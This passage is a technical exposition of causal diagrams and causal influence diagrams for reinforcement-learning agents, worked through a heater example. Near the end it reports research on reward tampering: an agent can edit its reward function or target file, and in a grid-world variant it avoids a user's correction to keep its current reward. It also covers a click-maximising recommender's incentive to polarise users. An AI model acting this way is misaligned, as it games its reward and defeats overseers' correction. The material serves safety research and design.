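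The property holds again if we also account for the other parents of R′. If it is freezing outside, the room starts at 20 degrees, and the heater is on, then the room ends at 18 degrees on average, no matter who switched the heater on. According to Dawid, Pearl reads every arrow in a causal diagram this way, so that each variable, given its parents, has the same distribution whether the parents' values arose by themselves or someone set them.

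For an agent, this is the claim that the environment's arrows still hold when the agent's policy changes. The claim is false if, for example, a person has to walk into the room to press the switch and lets in cold air. The room's temperature then depends on who turned the heater on as well as on whether it is on, so the augmented graph needs an arrow from F_H to R′.

### The charge of reification

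Dawid compares the arrows in a probabilistic DAG to construction lines in an architect's plan or contour lines on a map. These lines help people use the plan or map, but they don't exist in the house or on the ground. He considers it a philosophical error, *reification*, to treat such an arrow as a real influence of one thing on another.

He thinks much of causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from data, rests on this error. An analyst finds independences in the data, draws a DAG that represents them, and reads its arrows as causes. Dawid had already questioned this practice in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), where he asked researchers to keep formal causal language separate from intuitive causal assumptions.

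Even an augmented DAG may contain arrows that are not causal. Dawid's example is an *instrumental variable* Z, which researchers use to estimate the effect of X on Y when an unrecorded variable affects both. The usual graph has an arrow from Z to X, and Dawid adds a node for interventions on X alone. He then replaces the arrow with an unrecorded variable that affects both Z and X. The new graph implies the same independences among the original variables and the intervention node, so in his reading the arrow does not mean that Z affects X. He notes that Hernán and Robins, epidemiologists who read arrows as direct effects, treat the two graphs as different.

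An analyst can use the dates in an agent's log to answer part of Dawid's objection. The heater's setting comes before the room's next temperature, which comes before the reward, so the analyst can reject the second and third graphs without an experiment. But dates can't rule out a common cause. In the heater's ordinary log, the weather could account for some or all of the association between H and R′.

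### Pearl's reply

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, develops the theory behind these graphs. He treats causal inference as a way to help someone make a decision. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs to know how long the headache is likely to last with aspirin and without it. The statistical problem is to work out when we can use other people's records to estimate those two distributions of headache duration. The assumptions that allow this are independences involving nodes such as F_A, and Dawid says that we should not draw further causal conclusions from the directions of the arrows.

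Pearl objects that we can't build such a graph without causal arrows. His example has three variables, X, Y and U, with an arrow between every pair, so it implies no independences. The graph with every arrow reversed fits the same data equally well. But when we add an intervention node for X, the original graph implies that setting X doesn't affect U, while the reversed graph implies that it doesn't affect Y. If X is the heater, Y the room and U the weather, then in the reversed graph the heater and the room change the weather. We therefore have to know which way the arrows go before adding the node, and we can't learn this from the independences.

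Pearl also argues that people don't store causal knowledge as lists of independence statements. He writes that after 37 years with Dawid's notation, he still can't look at four such statements and be sure that no symbol is missing. With a DAG, he may be unsure about an arrow, but he never doubts that the graph represents what he does know, such as the fact that roosters don't cause the sunrise. He used a similar intervention node in the early 1990s but dropped it because he thought it cluttered the graph with information it already contained.

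In a 2022 response to Pearl, Dawid says that this misdescribes his method. He starts with the augmented graph, which includes the intervention node F_T, and chooses its arrows to match his causal assumptions. He never adds an intervention node to a purely observational graph. With a treatment T and a response Y, he would draw F_T → T → Y if he thought the treatment might work and nothing else linked the two, and F_T → T ← Y if he thought the treatment had no effect. The two graphs look equivalent only when F_T is left out.

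Dawid and Pearl largely agree on the starting point. Both think that independences in observational data aren't enough, and that an analyst must bring causal assumptions to the graph. Dawid describes Pearl's diagrams as augmented DAGs with the intervention nodes left implicit. He accepts that Pearl's reading is clear, and Pearl accepts that Dawid's framework can handle questions about interventions. Dawid has also shown that when every variable has its own intervention node, reversing any arrow changes what the graph implies, so every arrow has causal meaning.

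They disagree about whether to draw the nodes. Dawid wants them drawn because without them a reader may not know whether a DAG's arrows are causal, and the assumptions behind the arrows may go unexamined. These seem good reasons to draw at least one such node on a graph of an agent, at the action, where a change of policy or an outside intervention would enter. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) also uses the nodes, to define causal relations as independences. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, reformulate Dawid's theory and connect it to models of the outcomes a person would have under different treatments.

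Another dispute is about causes that nobody can control. Dawid's approach treats a cause as something that people could, at least in principle, manipulate. Pearl wants to say that the moon causes the tides without imagining someone moving the moon. The heater's graph raises the same question, because nobody can set the outdoor temperature. Dawid finds the idea of one variable "listening to" another obscure, but he agrees that manipulation may not be the only valid basis for causality. He suggests looking for relationships that stay the same in different places, such as cities or hospitals. If similar rooms lose heat at the same rate in Oslo and Rome, that would give the arrow from O to R′ a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone changing the weather.

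Pearl's other complaint is that Dawid's framework can't be used to work out what would have happened to a particular person. Structural causal models can, but Dawid replies that the answers may depend on assumptions that no data can check. Suppose a randomised trial finds that 40% of patients recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1, and that nobody recorded their ages. In one model, treatment 0 cures the youngest 40% and treatment 1 the youngest 30%, so everyone who recovered on treatment 1 would also have recovered on treatment 0. In another, treatment 0 still cures the youngest 40% but treatment 1 cures the oldest 30%, so nobody who recovered on treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0. Both models have the same arrow from treatment to recovery, and both fit the trial results perfectly.

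## What a missing arrow claims

The assumptions of a causal diagram lie in its missing arrows, and the one-step heater graph has four of them. Its five variables make ten pairs, of which six have an arrow and these don't:

- O and R have no arrow because, at the first step, the room's starting temperature is unrelated to the weather;
- O and the reward have none because the agent earns nothing for good weather in itself;
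- R and the reward have none because only the next temperature counts, not the current one;
- H and the reward have none because running the heater costs the agent nothing.

Each of these claims could be false. For example, if the programmer deducts half a point whenever the heater is on, to save electricity, the graph needs an arrow from H to the reward.

A missing arrow rules out only a direct effect, so the heater still affects the reward through R′. A definition by Hernán and Robins, which Dawid quotes, also requires a causal graph to include every common cause of any two of its variables, including unmeasured ones. A graph can therefore be wrong because it omits a common cause, even if all its arrows are correct.

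### The d-separation rule

Missing arrows also have joint consequences. Together they determine which variables must be independent once others are known, and *d-separation* is the rule for working this out. To find out whether a graph implies that X and Y are independent given a set of known variables Z:

1. List every path between X and Y, whichever way its arrows point.
2. On each path, sort the variables between the two ends into colliders, where two arrows of the path meet head to head, and non-colliders.
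3. Check whether Z blocks the path. It does if at least one non-collider on the path is in Z. It also does if the path has a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.
4. If Z blocks every path, then X and Y are *d-separated* by Z, and they are independent given Z. A single open path is enough for them to be possibly dependent.

The rule extends the behaviour of chains, forks and colliders to paths of any length. Here it is at work on the heater:

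| Variables | Known | What happens on the paths | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| O and reward | R′ | every path reaches the reward through R′, a non-collider there | independent |
| O and R | nothing | all four paths have a collider, at H or R′ | independent |
| O and R | reward | R′ is a collider, and its descendant is known | possibly dependent |

The last row is the least obvious. If the agent got a very low reward on a day when the room started warm, it was probably cold outside.

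Listing paths is tedious in a large graph, and Dawid describes an equivalent test, called *moralisation*, that avoids it. To test whether X and Y are independent given Z, you first delete every variable except X, Y, Z and their ancestors (the variables with a directed path to any of them). Next, you draw a line between any two parents of the same child that aren't already joined, and erase all the arrowheads. If no remaining route from X to Y avoids Z, then X and Y are independent given Z. In the last row of the table, the reward is known and every other variable is its ancestor, so nothing gets deleted. O and R share the child H, so the second step joins them directly, with no known variable between them.

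### The Markov property as missing arrows

In a graph, the Markov property is a set of missing arrows from earlier steps to the next state. Three steps of an MDP, leaving out the rewards, have these arrows:

- from S₀ to A₀, and from both to S₁;
- from S₁ to A₁, and from both to S₂.

No arrow runs from S₀ or A₀ to S₂, so any path from the first step to S₂ must end with an arrow out of S₁ or A₁. That node is a non-collider on the path because an arrow leaves it. Conditioning on S₁ and A₁ therefore blocks every path and makes S₂ independent of S₀ and A₀.

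Adding an arrow from S₀ to S₂ would break the Markov property, because the arrow is a path with no variable in the middle, so no known variable can block it. For the heater, the Markov property amounts to six missing arrows, from each of O₀, R₀ and H₀ to each of O₂ and R₂.

A hidden variable can break the property without any such arrow. Suppose the room has thick brick walls that store heat, and nobody measures their temperature W. A room at 18 degrees that was recently at 22 has warmer walls than one that was recently at 14, so it will cool more slowly. The path R₀ → W₁ → R₂ passes through nothing measured at step 1. Remembering one more step doesn't restore the property, because the path R₀ → W₁ → W₂ → R₃ passes through nothing measured at steps 1 and 2.

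Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) based a test procedure on this difference in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. They test whether the Markov property holds when the state is the latest measurement alone, then when it is the latest two measurements and the action between them, and so on. If the test stops rejecting the property at some length, a history of that length is a reasonable choice of state. If it keeps rejecting the property however long the history gets, the environment probably has a hidden state.

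The test uses two learned models. One predicts the next measurement from the current measurement and action, and the other predicts the previous step from the same inputs. If the Markov property holds, the two models' errors should be unrelated, even if only one model is accurate. Shi and colleagues applied their method to simulated data and to records from mobile health studies. In almost all cases, policies learned from the states the method selected earned the most reward.

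### What data can refute

If every common cause is in the graph and in the log, every missing arrow can be tested with data. Any two variables without an arrow between them are d-separated by some set of other variables, and the parents of the later variable are one such set. For H and the reward, that set is just R′. If the log shows that, at the same final temperature, the reward is half a point lower when the heater was on, then the missing arrow from H to the reward is wrong, or something else in the graph is. The log alone isn't enough to tell which, because a software fault that both switched the heater on and corrupted the reward would produce a similar difference.

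A drawn arrow is much harder to refute than a missing one. According to the theorem behind d-separation, as Bareinboim and colleagues state it, if Z d-separates X and Y, they are independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the graph. If it doesn't, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. Finding dependence where the graph implies independence therefore refutes the graph, but finding independence where the graph allows dependence does not.

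These tests also can't check some missing arrows. Suppose the heater's controller also reads the electricity tariff T, and the log has the tariff, the heater setting and the next room temperature but not the weather. The engineer draws T → H → R′ and leaves out an arrow from T to R′ because the tariff doesn't directly affect room temperature. Without conditioning, T and R′ are associated because the tariff affects the heater. Conditioning on H blocks that route but opens another, T → H ← O → R′, because H is a collider on it. The log would therefore show an association with or without a direct arrow from T to R′, so the engineer has to rely on knowing how tariffs work. The graph has the same shape as Dawid's graph of an instrumental variable, where both of the implied independences involve the unrecorded variable.

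### The missing double-headed arrow

In the tariff example, the unrecorded weather affects both the heater and the room, so a graph of the recorded variables needs a double-headed arrow between H and R′ in the notation of Bareinboim and colleagues. Anyone who uses this notation and draws no such arrow between two variables is assuming that they share no hidden common cause. Drawing no double-headed arrows at all means assuming this for every pair of variables, which is a lot to assume and easy to overlook because nothing on the page marks it.

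For an agent, the most important pairs are an action and each of its consequences. Bareinboim and colleagues define "no unmeasured confounder" by two conditions on each action. Every variable in the graph that affected the action must be in the history available to a new policy. Any other influence on the action must be random noise, unrelated to the noise in the rest of the system. When both hold, an analyst can work out from old records how the new policy would perform, as long as the records include the actions it would take.

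The heater's own log meets the conditions because the controller is a program that reads only O and R, and the log contains both. If the outdoor temperature were deleted from the log, the conditions would fail, even though the room and the controller had not changed. It is harder to be sure that records of human decisions meet the conditions, because a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail, or a manager may hear a rumour about a delivery, and the log contains only the decision.

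### A store with a hidden error

The store that Bareinboim and colleagues use as an example shows how much can depend on one hidden common cause. Its stocking errors made the manager's records misleading about the next day's stock, and they do the same to the profits. The stock S is 1 if the store is full and 0 if it is empty. The order X is 1 if the manager buys goods, and the profit Y is 1 on a good day and 0 otherwise. Three unrecorded influences also take the values 0 and 1: an operation error E, which is 1 on 90% of days, and fluctuations in demand D and in prices V, each of which is 1 on 10% of days. All three are independent of one another. The equations are

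- X = S ⊕ E
- Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ E ⊕ V
- S′ = (S or X) ⊕ E ⊕ D

where S′ is the next day's stock, and a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. Combining a quantity with 1 in this way flips it, and combining it with 0 leaves it alone. Without E and V, the profit would be S ⊕ X, so the store would make money if the manager restocked it when it was empty or bought nothing when it was full. The error and the price fluctuation each flip that result.

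Take a day in the records when the store was empty and the manager ordered nothing, so S = 0 and X = 0. By the first equation, E must have been 0 that day. The profit was then

Y = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ V = V

which is 1 on 10% of such days. The expected profit is 0.1.

Now let a program place the orders, and let it order nothing when the store is empty. This replaces the first equation with X = 0. The program's choice has nothing to do with the error, so E is again 1 on 90% of days, and the profit is

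Y = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ E ⊕ V = E ⊕ V

This is 1 if exactly one of E and V is 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The stock and the order are unchanged, but the expected profit is more than eight times as high.

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Stock | Order | Expected profit in the manager's records | Expected profit if a program imposes the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | nothing | 0.1 | 0.82 |
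| empty | goods | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| full | nothing | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| full | goods | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The first column of profits is constant because the manager's equation makes S ⊕ X equal to E, so the profit is always E ⊕ E ⊕ V, which is V. The manager therefore makes money when the price fluctuates and loses money when it doesn't. Without a fluctuation, the manager loses money in two ways. On days with an error, the manager follows the sensible rule of restocking an empty store and leaving a full one alone, but the error turns the profit into a loss. On days without an error, the manager breaks the rule and loses money as a result.

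To compare whole policies, Bareinboim and colleagues discount future profits by 10% a day, so that tomorrow's profit counts for 0.9 of today's, the next day's for 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 10, so the manager's policy is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. The best policy for the program is to buy goods exactly when the store is full, which is worth 0.82 × 10 = 8.2. This would be a bad policy for most shops, but it works here because an error reverses the outcome nine days out of ten. A program that copied the manager's usual habit, restocking when empty and not when full, would earn only 0.18 a day, or 1.8 in total.

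The error E creates the path X ← E → Y. In the records this path is open, so an order is evidence about the error as well as a cause of the profit. Imposing an order removes the arrow from E to X, which leaves only the order's effect. Since E isn't recorded, the correct graph of S, X and Y has a double-headed arrow between X and Y. An analyst who left it out would take 0.1 to be the expected profit from leaving an empty store empty.

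Testing the Markov property wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the property holds in the manager's records and also when the program is in charge. The two sets of data simply describe two different MDPs. Nor would a longer log help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for any environment with this graph, another environment with the same graph gives the same transition probabilities and expected rewards in the records but different ones when someone imposes the actions. It's easy to invent a rival for this store. Suppose that profits arrive on a random 10% of days whatever anyone does, and that the next day's stock is

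S′ = (S and X) ⊕ D

If the manager behaves as before, this second store produces the same records as the first. But in the second store, a program that orders nothing when the store is empty still makes an expected profit of 0.1.

Recording the errors would reveal the problem but not fully solve it. The manager always restocked an empty store on a day with an error, so the records contain no case of an empty store, an error and no order. Most of the days the program would face are of this kind. Methods that reweight old data work only if every relevant action has some chance of occurring in every situation, an assumption called *positivity*. To learn the profits without knowing the equations, someone has to try the order choices missing from the records.

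### From "independent" to "no arrow"

In the store's records, profit is also independent of both stock and orders, even though both appear in the equation for profit. Someone who inferred the graph from this independence would delete both arrows and conclude that how the store is managed makes no difference to profit.

The deletion assumes *faithfulness*, which holds if every independence in the data follows from d-separation in the graph. This is the converse of the rule that d-separated variables are independent, and causal discovery often relies on both. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) isolates the part needed to delete an arrow, *adjacency faithfulness*, under which two variables have no arrow between them if they are independent given some set of others. It also notes that this assumption can fail in many ways.

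Effects can cancel, for one thing. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give an example in which X affects Z both directly and through Y:

- Y = αX + ε₁
- Z = βY − αβX + ε₂

The ε's are independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Z = β(αX + ε₁) − αβX + ε₂ = βε₁ + ε₂

in which X no longer appears. X and Z are independent, although the graph has an arrow from X to Z and a second route through Y.

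This can happen even when the heater affects the reward by a single route. On a mild day (O = 15), with no draughts and a room that starts at 20 degrees, the room ends at 21 degrees with the heater on and 19 with it off. Both are equally far from the target, so the reward is the same. If the agent sets the heater by tossing a coin, the heater and the reward are independent in a log of such days, although the heater affects the reward through R′. If it is 16 degrees outside instead, the room ends at 21.2 or 19.2 degrees, which are not equally far from the target, so the heater and the reward are dependent.

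This fragility is the usual argument for faithfulness. An exact cancellation needs numbers that match exactly, which will almost never happen if the numbers are set independently of one another. The argument is weaker for designed systems, since a good controller cancels outside effects on purpose. It also doesn't account for limited data. If two effects nearly cancel, a test on a small log may not detect what remains, and an algorithm will then delete a real arrow. Averin and colleagues consider the assumption that the tests give correct answers arguably more fragile in practice than faithfulness.

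An agent with a fixed policy violates faithfulness even without cancellation. The heater's setting never varies among steps with the same outdoor and room temperatures, so it has no association with R′ among those steps. An algorithm that relied on faithfulness could therefore delete the arrow between them. If the agent sometimes picks a setting at random instead, the association appears and the algorithm keeps the arrow.

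Faithfulness has uses besides deleting arrows. Shi and colleagues use it to argue that a hidden state will break the Markov property. The hidden state leaves a path open between the past and the next measurement. An open path allows dependence but doesn't guarantee it, so they need faithfulness to conclude that the dependence exists.

### Arrows that come and go

A robot arm can move a cube only by touching it. Most of the time the arm is too far away to affect the cube within the next fraction of a second. An arrow from the arm's action to the cube's next position seems wrong at those moments, but leaving it out would be wrong when the arm makes contact.

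A fixed graph has to include an arrow even for a rare direct effect, since a missing arrow claims that there is never one. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) point out that the graph therefore needs arrows between any two objects that could ever interact, however unlikely that is. Their graph has arrows from every part of the state, and from the action, to every part of the next state. It rules out direct effects only within a time step and from steps before the current one. The graph is correct, but the same graph would be correct for almost any collection of objects on a table.

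They therefore define a *local* causal graph for each state s. They keep only the fixed graph's arrows that are active in s, meaning that the child still depends on the parent when its other parents are known. If the heater had a safety switch that cut the power above 28 degrees, the fixed graph would have an arrow from H to R′. The local graph would include that arrow for a room at 20 degrees but not for a room at 30 degrees.

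Seitzer and colleagues prove that the arrow from the action A to the next state of object j is present in the local graph exactly when the two are dependent given S = s. The policy that produces the data must give every action some chance, for the same reason that a heater with a fixed policy seems to do nothing. They measure the strength of the dependence by

C(s) = I(S′ⱼ ; A | S = s)

This is the mutual information between the action and the object's next state, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent. A neural network estimates it by predicting the object's next position for many randomly chosen actions. The agent has influence at that moment if the predictions differ, and none if they are all alike.

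In a simulated pick-and-place task, they checked this measure against a rule of thumb for how far the arm could move in one step. When comparing a state where the arm had influence with one where it didn't, the measure ranked the state with influence higher about 97% of the time. A method based on a neural network's attention weights did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Robots also learned manipulation tasks from less data when they received a bonus for reaching states where they had influence. *CAIMAN* (2025) uses a similar bonus for robots that have to move themselves as well as an object.

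The local graph describes a situation rather than the action taken in it. Suppose the robot's arm is right next to the cube and pulls away. The graph still has an arrow from the action to the cube, because a different action would have pushed the cube. The arrow correctly shows that the robot could affect the cube, but showing what moved the cube requires a different graph.

*Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that redraws the graph at each time step. In its example of three billiard balls, a fixed graph needs arrows between all the balls, whereas the model starts each step with no arrows between different balls. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning then add the connections. One set selects the balls that are interacting and connects them to a node for the force between them, and another selects the balls that force will affect. When ball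 1 hits ball 2, both have arrows to and from the force, while ball 3 has only an arrow to its own next state. On physical prediction tasks, the model did better than versions with dense graphs, particularly when predicting further ahead or when the number of objects changed.

Sometimes a system switches among only a few graphs. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) tests an agent in a simulated world of coloured objects, where changing one object's colour sets off changes in others. In one version, the effects follow a fork when the first object is red and a fully connected graph otherwise. The agent has to experiment to learn both graphs and which colours lead to each.

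A missing arrow implies much less in a graph that is redrawn at each step than in a fixed graph. It rules out a direct effect only at the current step, and the effect may appear at the next. A graph of a single step therefore can't show that a robot is unable to move a cube, and it's a poor basis for claims about what an agent could gain by influencing something.

Redrawing the arrows also does not account for hidden common causes. *WhatIf* (2026) is a model for robot manipulation that recomputes its graph at every step from the physical state, the recorded history and the chosen action. Its equations still assume that the recorded history contains everything the robot's earlier policy used to choose its actions. If a person had steered the robot while watching from an angle that no camera covered, the model could make the same mistake as the analyst who trusted the store's records.

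## Decisions and rewards in the graph

An ordinary causal diagram treats the heater's setting like any other variable. To work out what an agent could gain by observing or influencing something, we also need to know which variable the agent controls and what its training maximizes. A *causal influence diagram* adds this information by giving every node one of three types. *Chance nodes*, usually circles, are ordinary variables. *Decision nodes*, usually squares, are the agent's actions. *Utility nodes*, usually diamonds, are numbers whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize. In the heater's diagram, O, R and R′ are chance nodes, H is the decision and the reward is the utility.

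Analysts traditionally used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems.

### Arrows into a decision

An arrow into a chance or utility node has its usual causal meaning. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the agent can observe the parent when it decides. Many authors draw these links as dotted lines. The link from O to H means the agent can read the outdoor thermometer, whether or not it uses the reading. In the earlier graphs, retraining the agent to ignore that thermometer removed the arrow from O to H, but in an influence diagram the arrow stays because the agent could still use the reading. If a link is missing, the agent can't observe that variable, so no policy can depend on it.

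Every node except the decision node has an equation, and the policy supplies the missing one. Choosing a policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, where interventions work as before. An *optimal* policy is any policy that maximizes expected utility.

The utility node has to represent what the agent maximizes. If the heater's designer hopes for low electricity bills but the reward doesn't depend on them, the bills don't belong in the utility. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI agents, similarly argues that an incentive that doesn't enter the agent's decision problem has no effect on its behaviour, however people describe it.

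### What is worth knowing

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The test for this is to compare the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with and without an information link from the variable to the decision. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, because otherwise adding the link would create a loop.

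Suppose the room starts at 20 degrees with no draughts, and the reward is minus the distance between R′ and 20. Half the days are freezing (O = 0) and half are hot (O = 25). An agent that sees the outdoor temperature runs the heater only on freezing days, earning −2 on those and −1 on hot ones, for an average of −1.5. An agent that can't see it might always run the heater, earning −2 on freezing days and −3 on hot ones, or never run it, earning −4 and −1. Both policies average −2.5, so seeing the outdoor temperature adds an average of one point a day.

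A variable can have value of information in a diagram exactly when it is *not* d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. If an existing observation fails this test, its information link is *nonrequisite*, meaning that the agent can act optimally without it.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The program receives a step count and an estimate of walking distance, which a fitness tracker calculates from the step count alone. The estimate is useless because its only connection to fitness is through the step count, which the program already has. Knowing the user's actual physical activity would be useful, but the program can't measure it.

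Deleting all the nonrequisite links produces the *minimal reduction* of the diagram, which matters for two of the other three concepts.

### What an optimal agent responds to

A variable X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the agent's decision with the policy held fixed. A diagram allows a response incentive on X exactly when the diagram's minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision.

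Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical university whose program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. A student's race affects which school they attend, and the school affects their education and later grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so the link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite, and deleting it leaves no path from gender to the prediction. The path from race through the school to the prediction remains, so there can be a response incentive on race even though race is not an input to the program. Whenever such an incentive exists, every optimal policy is *counterfactually unfair* with respect to race, meaning that changing an applicant's race would change some predictions.

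Race has no value of information in this diagram, because once the program knows the school, race provides no more information about grades. If the university hides the school from the program, there is no longer a path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears, but race would now be useful if the program could find it out. A designer who checked only the value of information would therefore approve the original system and worry about the one with the school hidden, even though it is safer. That worry would have some basis, since another input, such as a postcode, might reveal race unexpectedly.

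Response incentives can also be desirable. A designer would usually want an agent to respond to its shutdown button.

### What is worth controlling

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by also choosing that variable's equation. The graph allows this if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to a utility node.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, shows with an example why the useless links must be removed first. Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and checking whether his newspaper has arrived. The full diagram has a directed path from the newspaper through the sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. But the arrow from the newspaper to the sprinkler is a nonrequisite link, and Mr Jones would gain nothing by controlling newspaper deliveries. He would gain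 from controlling the weather, although he can't.

An *instrumental control incentive* covers only variables that the agent can affect. A diagram allows one on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends there. The definition separates the effect that goes through X from all the decision's other effects. For every optimal policy, there must be some alternative decision d for which

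E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U(X_d) is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else still followed the agent's actual decision.

Suppose the programmer deducts half a point whenever the heater runs. On a freezing day the best choice is still to run it, which brings the room to 18 degrees and earns −2.5. With the heater off, the room would have ended at 16 degrees. To isolate the effect through the room, we set R′ to 16 but keep the deduction, which gives −4.5. This differs from −2.5, so there is an instrumental control incentive on R′. Switching the heater off would instead earn −4, because it would also avoid the deduction.

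The table applies all four criteria to the heater example, with two variables added. One is a display that shows the outdoor temperature rounded to the nearest five degrees, which the agent can see alongside the exact reading. The other is the room's humidity, which falls when the heater runs and does not affect the reward.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
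|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Room temperature now | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Rounded display | no | no | no | no |
| Next room temperature | does not apply | no | possible | possible |
| Humidity afterwards | does not apply | no | no | no |

The last row shows that instrumental control incentives don't include side effects, because they cover only effects that help the agent earn utility. The agent dries the air whenever it runs the heater, but it gains nothing by doing so. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a separate *impact incentive* that includes side effects.

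### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues also apply the criteria to an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user and maximizes clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the algorithm to polarise people so that they click more predictably. The diagram has these arrows:

- from the user's original opinions to the algorithm's model of them;
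- from that model to the choice of posts, as an information link;
- from the original opinions and the posts to the user's later opinions;
- from the posts and the later opinions to clicks.

The choice of posts is the decision, and clicks are the utility. The path from posts through later opinions to clicks means the algorithm may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that provoke strong emotions could raise the click rate.

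Removing either arrow on this path would remove the incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that designers can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, but they can change the objective. In the redesigned system, the utility is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the utility.

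Suppose a calm post would get three clicks, and the user would click three times on later posts. A polarizing post would get only two clicks but would lead the user to click six times later. An algorithm that maximizes actual clicks picks the polarizing post, by eight clicks to six. If the algorithm instead maximizes the clicks predicted on the assumption that the user's opinions haven't changed, the later posts count for three clicks in both cases, and it picks the calm post, by six to five.

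The redesign can fail if the prediction model learns from users whose opinions earlier posts have already changed. The model might then predict the six later clicks, and the original problem would return. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it on its own.

The algorithm might also polarise users without any incentive to do so. If the polarising post would get four clicks from a user with the original opinions, the redesigned system would choose it because it would have seven predicted clicks rather than six. The user's opinions would then change as a side effect.

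### A node for the reward function

In an MDP, a fixed rule turns each state into a reward, so the rule doesn't need a node. In a real system the rule is a piece of software, which often learns from human feedback, and a capable agent might be able to alter it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a node Θₜ for the parameters of the reward function at each time step:

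Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

An arrow from the action A₁ to Θ₂ means that the agent's action can affect which reward function applies at the next step. This includes innocent effects, such as a user correcting the reward function after watching the agent make a mistake. It also includes the agent rewriting the code or avoiding the correction. The arrow looks the same in all these cases, so the designers have to state separately which kinds of influence count as tampering.

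The new node creates the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which reaches the reward without going through the state of the world. Suppose the heater's target temperature is stored in a file that the agent can edit. On a freezing day, running the heater brings the room to 18 degrees and earns −2. Leaving the heater off and changing the target to 16 earns 0, the highest possible reward, though the room stays at 16 degrees.

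Everitt and colleagues study this problem in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its task is to collect diamonds, but at first the reward function wrongly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the error. The agent can also walk onto tiles that change how much each object is worth. An optimal reinforcement learning agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects everything.

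One solution is for the agent to judge all future states by its *current* reward function. This deletes the arrows from Θ₂ to the rewards the agent maximizes at step 1. But a longer path remains, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, because the future reward function determines the agent's future actions. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its current reward function, and in the grid world it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Another version plans as if it will always follow its current reward function. Its diagram has no path from Θ₂ to any reward, so it doesn't avoid the user or use the special tiles, and it eventually collects diamonds as intended.

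These results depend on other missing arrows, including the assumption that the reward function doesn't directly affect the state of the world. This would be false if people could inspect the reward function before deciding whether to cooperate with the agent. The agent might then gain by changing the function to impress them. Everitt and colleagues say that such assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

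They also use a node for the link between the world and the observations on which the reward depends. Holding a match to the heater's thermometer would change that link without warming the room. The first agent's path to the reward would then run through the false reading, so protecting the file with the target temperature would not help.

### What a path proves

The criteria determine whether a diagram *allows* an incentive, which means that at least one set of equations with those arrows produces it. Carey and colleagues prove this for control incentives with a simple construction. They take any directed path from the decision through X to the utility, and give every variable the value 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent's only optimal choice is 1, and the agent would lose a point if X became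 0. These equations fit the diagram, but they may be very different from those of the real system.

In the heater example, an incentive can disappear without any change to the arrows. If half the days are freezing and half are mild (O = 15), an agent that always runs the heater earns −2 on freezing days and −1 on mild ones. No policy does better, even one that reads the outdoor thermometer, because both settings earn −1 on a mild day. The outdoor temperature therefore has no value of information, although it was worth a point a day when the warmer days were hot. Everitt and colleagues accordingly conclude that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never show that one exists.

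A missing path supports a firmer conclusion because the conclusion holds for every set of equations that fits the diagram, but it applies only to optimal policies. If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but others may not. On a mild day, for example, an agent could choose the heater setting by the day of the week and still be optimal. A trained agent that falls short of optimal might use such a variable even when this lowers its reward, so the diagram doesn't replace a test of the agent.

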